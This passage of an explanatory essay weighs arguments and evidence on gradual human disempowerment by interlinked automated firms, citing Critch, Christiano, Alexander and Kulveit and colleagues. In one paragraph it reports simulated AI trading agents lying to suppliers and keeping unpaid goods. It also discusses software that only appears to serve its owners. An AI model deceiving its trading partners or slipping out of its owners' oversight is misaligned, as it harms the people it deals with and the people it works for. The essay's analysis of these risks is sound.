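|---|---|---|
| 95% | 6,900 times | 69% |
| 75% | 1,070 times | 11% |
| 50% | 105 times | 1% |
| 25% | 10 times | 0.1% |

Christiano estimated that owners who save 95% of their income would lose about half their share, though this calculation gives about a third. Either figure supports his argument, since 5% of the income from a fast-growing economy would pay for a very comfortable life. But he also estimated that people worldwide save only about 25% of their income. Owners who continued to save at that rate would become ten times richer but lose almost all their influence, unless taxes moved wealth back to them.

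Christiano then asked for a concrete example of how Chinese and American manufacturers would cooperate better than their countries could. Critch suggested that two monopolies might agree to charge each other less. That could happen, but it doesn't explain why the companies would cut their owners out of the gains.

Christiano's position has gaps too. It depends on software actually serving its owners, but he acknowledged that customers may be reasonably happy with software that only appears to, so commercial pressure may not be enough to fix the problem. Even a firm that serves its shareholders perfectly could harm people who own no shares, for example by bidding up the price of land and water beyond what they can pay.

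Another commenter argued that the leading powers are few enough to bargain with each other and would have the strength and motive to prevent their own destruction, especially if honest AI advisers warned them. Critch still saw a 10% or greater chance that, this century, competing cultures would gradually give up control until humanity died out. This was a personal estimate, which he gave without a calculation.

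### From the ascended economy to gradual disempowerment

Critch credited part of the idea to the blogger and psychiatrist Scott Alexander. In Alexander's *Ascended Economy?* (2016), a company makes batteries for electric cars. Its inventor wants to improve the world, its workers want to feed their families, its chief executive wants a yacht, and its customers want to drive their children to football practice. The company replaces the inventor, the workers and the chief executive with software and robots, because each change raises profits. An automated fund then buys the shares, and the batteries go into trucks that carry materials between other automated firms, in an economy that grows quickly but benefits nobody.

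Alexander reduced the network to two firms, a steelmaker that needs mining robots and a mining-robot maker that needs steel. They could keep trading forever even if nobody else wanted either product.

He also explained why such a loop might never start. The first firms have to sell to people, and later firms sell to earlier ones, so every firm should serve people directly or indirectly. People would also own the first firms, and through them the rest. He thought the loop could form mainly by accident, for instance if a hundred layers of firms separated a mine from its final customers and each layer slightly misread what the next one wanted. If each layer passed on 99% of what the customers wanted, only about 37% would be left at the end. Real errors needn't accumulate this way, because customers stop buying a pump that doesn't work, however many firms helped to make it.

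In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) extend the argument from firms to culture and governments. They argue that these systems serve people partly because they need people. Firms need workers, who then have money to spend. Governments need taxpayers and soldiers, so they have reasons to provide schools and grant rights. If AI replaces people in these roles, voting and shopping may continue but have much less influence on governments and firms. This could happen without any AI system seeking power and without a sudden jump in what AI can do.

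Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two outcomes. In relative disempowerment, people remain rich but control a shrinking part of the economy, like the owners in the last row of the table. In absolute disempowerment, they can't afford necessities because automated firms outbid them for land, energy and raw materials. The first doesn't have to lead to the second, and predicting it requires much weaker assumptions.

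The paper also quotes a 2024 estimate by Critch, who gave a 50% chance that humanity will gradually cede control to AI in a way that leads to extinction. He put most of that probability between 2030 and 2040. The estimate is a personal judgement and far above his 2021 figure, so it shows how worried he is but gives others little reason to adopt it.

Critics have questioned both how likely such scenarios are and whether handing over decisions is bad. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* puts them at about a tenth as likely as an extreme concentration of power among a few people, or a catastrophe from misaligned AI. It argues that well-aligned AI might make better decisions than people do and give people more real control over events. It also suggests that people could fix problems as they appear, for example by asking their AI advisers whether a new way of running a firm or a government would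 leave them powerless.

Defenders reply that advice from AI systems may not be enough. An AI adviser trained to obey the law might correctly warn that the government needs drastic reform, but refuse to help with anything that could destabilise it. This is plausible for a revolution but less convincing for ordinary remedies such as taxes or limits on automated ownership, which an adviser could legally help people campaign for.

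*Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026) makes a different criticism, that Kulveit and colleagues include only feedback that makes matters worse and leave out conflict, political movements and people who change course when they see what is happening. Jedlička also expects major disruption before the technology is ready, because people will anticipate the technology. For instance, workers at a parts plant might strike over robots that their employer doesn't plan to buy for years.

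History supports Jedlička's view that people would resist, but he doesn't show that they would win. Expecting automation can also speed it up. Kulveit and colleagues point out that people may stop training for jobs they expect to disappear. If young people stop becoming machinists, factories will need robots sooner.

### Customers, owners, governments and workers

There are several economic reasons to doubt that automated firms could do without people. One is final demand, since someone has to want the products. Kulveit and colleagues put consumer spending at about 70% of US economic output, so a firm that ignored consumers would give up the largest market.

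Trade between automated firms doesn't change this by itself. Suppose the firms sell 20% of their output to people and 80% to one another. The goods in the 80% help to make other goods, of which 20% again go to people, and so on. The shares add up to 20% + 16% + 12.8% + … = 100%, so all the work eventually serves people, even though the network looks almost closed. This is true only if the firms don't keep using the 80% to build more factories for their own sake. In Alexander's loop, nothing goes to people in any round, so the total stays at zero.

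Somebody would have to finance a loop like that for years without getting anything from it. Human investors have no reason to do this, so the answer to the demand question depends largely on who owns the firms.

In *Capital in the 22nd Century*, Trammell and Patel (2025) expect people to keep ownership but inequality to grow. They argue that in the past, machines and workers needed each other. A firm with a thousand hammers and ten workers gains little from another hammer, so returns fall as owners accumulate more capital. If robots could do all the work, another robot would always be useful, and the most patient investors could end up owning nearly everything. Most people would then lose control to those investors rather than to the firms themselves.

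Some economists do not think that point is near. *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* notes that, in most estimates, firms have not found it easy to replace workers with capital, but says this could plausibly change once robots can do enough of what workers do. IZA World of Labor's *Who owns the robots rules the world* suggests that workers could also own some of the robots that replace them.

*Dos Capital* questions whether people would keep their property. It lists assumptions that Trammell and Patel leave unstated, including that people remain the main owners of capital, that they invest sensibly while competing with much smarter machines, and that governments respect property claims of any size. If the law let AI systems own firms, the systems that invested best could eventually own most firms.

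A country can forbid that, but legal ownership may not be enough to keep people in control. Rob Wiblin, in an interview about gradual disempowerment, asked why people would lose economic power if they owned all the AI systems and received the profits. Kulveit and colleagues warn with the example of the English landed aristocracy, which owned much of the country's wealth when the industrial revolution began but still lost power to entrepreneurs. The aristocrats didn't starve, though, so the example supports relative disempowerment better than absolute disempowerment.

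*How to Count AIs* (2026), a legal paper on corporations that AI systems would run for human owners, accepts that AI could come to control a large part of the economy this way. It argues that the gains from automating labour will go somewhere regardless, and that the remedies have to be political. It adds that an owner would not naturally let a corporation's assets serve the AI's private goals. This restrains the AI as long as the owner can tell what the assets are for, an ability people lose in Christiano's story.

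Governments have power over automated firms because factories need land and energy. Alexander imagined a ride-hailing program that pays anyone willing to run it, so a government would have to arrest every driver and passenger to shut it down. A steel mill is easier to stop because it can't move to another country overnight and officials can cut off its electricity. The firms in the steel loop would also have to pay for ore, land and power, so they would need to sell something the owners of those resources wanted.

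A government with the power to close automated firms may still be unwilling to use it. In one of Critch's versions, governments can't stop the production web without a civil war against the firms and the people who depend on them. Kulveit and colleagues compare a government funded by taxes on AI firms to one funded by oil, which can be less attentive to its citizens. If 60% of a government's revenue came from automated firms, closing them would also mean cutting pensions. A government that wanted to keep closure as an option would have to act while the share was much smaller.

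Workers also still have leverage. Pay for labour makes up about 60% of US output, a share that Kulveit and colleagues describe as stable for over a century. Partial automation can increase the leverage of the remaining workers. A plant with five technicians stops if all five stay at home, and its customers may have to stop too, as happened in the 1998 General Motors strikes.

High wages wouldn't prove that people are safe. Kulveit and colleagues include a simplified model in which wages rise while automation spreads, then collapse shortly before it is complete. The model assumes that machines will become able to do every task within a fixed time. If some tasks stayed out of reach, wages might never collapse.

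### The premises and the present facts

Competition rewards some automation, such as Amazon's ordering software and the scheduling software at Seagate's chip plant. But firms usually keep people in charge of large or unusual decisions. Critch's first premise is true only if this loses them customers, and there is little evidence that it does. In early tests at Seagate, the gain in speed over good custom rules was only about 1%, which a slower rival could survive.

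Preferential trade between automated firms is still hypothetical. Programs have exchanged orders since the 1970s, but firms choose suppliers mainly for price, quality and delivery. A fully automated bearing maker might answer a request for a quote in one second instead of one day, but if the bearings take three weeks to arrive, the buyer has little reason to prefer it. Speed matters more in services that firms can deliver instantly, such as computing or credit, so automated firms would probably favour one another there first.

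The evidence on whether regulators could keep control is mixed. They don't currently see most automated ordering, because no law requires firms to report it. They might still be able to follow it, since automated orders leave better records than phone calls do, and firms are already legally bound by what their software agrees to. However, US regulators took almost five months to publish their main account of the 2010 flash crash, which lasted 36 minutes. If regulators can explain events only months later, they could find a fault and prevent it from recurring, but they couldn't intervene while it was happening.

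There is some evidence, mostly from simulations, of agents pursuing bad objectives. In the vending-machine tests, some agents lied to suppliers or kept goods they hadn't paid for. This harmed their trading partners but raised the owner's profit, so it fits Critch's worry about firms that harm outsiders better than the claim that firms will abandon their shareholders. Anthropic's real shop agent did fail its owner by selling metal cubes at a loss, but that was incompetence, and a firm that kept doing it would lose out to competitors.

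Switching software off is already expensive, as Jaguar Land Rover's five-week stoppage showed. The company shut its systems down deliberately because it judged that leaving them on would be worse, and it later recovered. Critch's last premise holds only if a shutdown would do so much harm that no government would accept it, even to prevent a disaster. No present case comes close, although each firm that stops employing planners makes it a little harder to return to manual work.

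### What would make a production web more or less likely

Kulveit and colleagues suggest measuring how many major corporate decisions AI systems make, how much money they spend without supervision, and what share of the economy AI accounts for. These figures would show how far automation had gone, but all three could rise while people remained firmly in charge. Other observations would test the premises more directly:

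| What to observe | More likely if | Less likely if |
|---|---|---|
| Firms that keep human approval | They lose customers to firms that drop it | They do as well, or make fewer costly mistakes |
| Whom automated firms buy from | They favour one another even when others offer the same price and delivery | They choose suppliers as other firms do |
| Investigations of automated trade | They take longer each year, or end without an explanation | Officials can trace a chain of orders within days |
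| Owners' instructions | Boards can't get the software to change course or pay out cash | Changes take effect promptly |
| Repairs and spare parts | Factories run for years without human technicians or outside suppliers | They keep stopping when either is missing |
| Planned shutdowns | Firms can't get through a week without their software | They can, and they repeat the test regularly |

To test whether automated firms favor one another as suppliers, researchers would have to compare similar offers. Suppose automated firms make 10% of all bearings but supply 40% of the bearings that other automated firms buy. That is four times what chance would predict, but their bearings might be cheaper. Researchers would need to find cases where automated and other suppliers quoted the same price, quality and delivery date, and see which supplier the software chose.

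The shutdown test is probably the most useful, because it measures the last premise directly and firms can start it now. But a single firm's test may be misleading, because the pump maker might get through a week by phoning a bearing supplier whose own software is still running. Testing whether a region could manage would require the pump maker, the bearing supplier and the steel mill to switch off their software in the same week.
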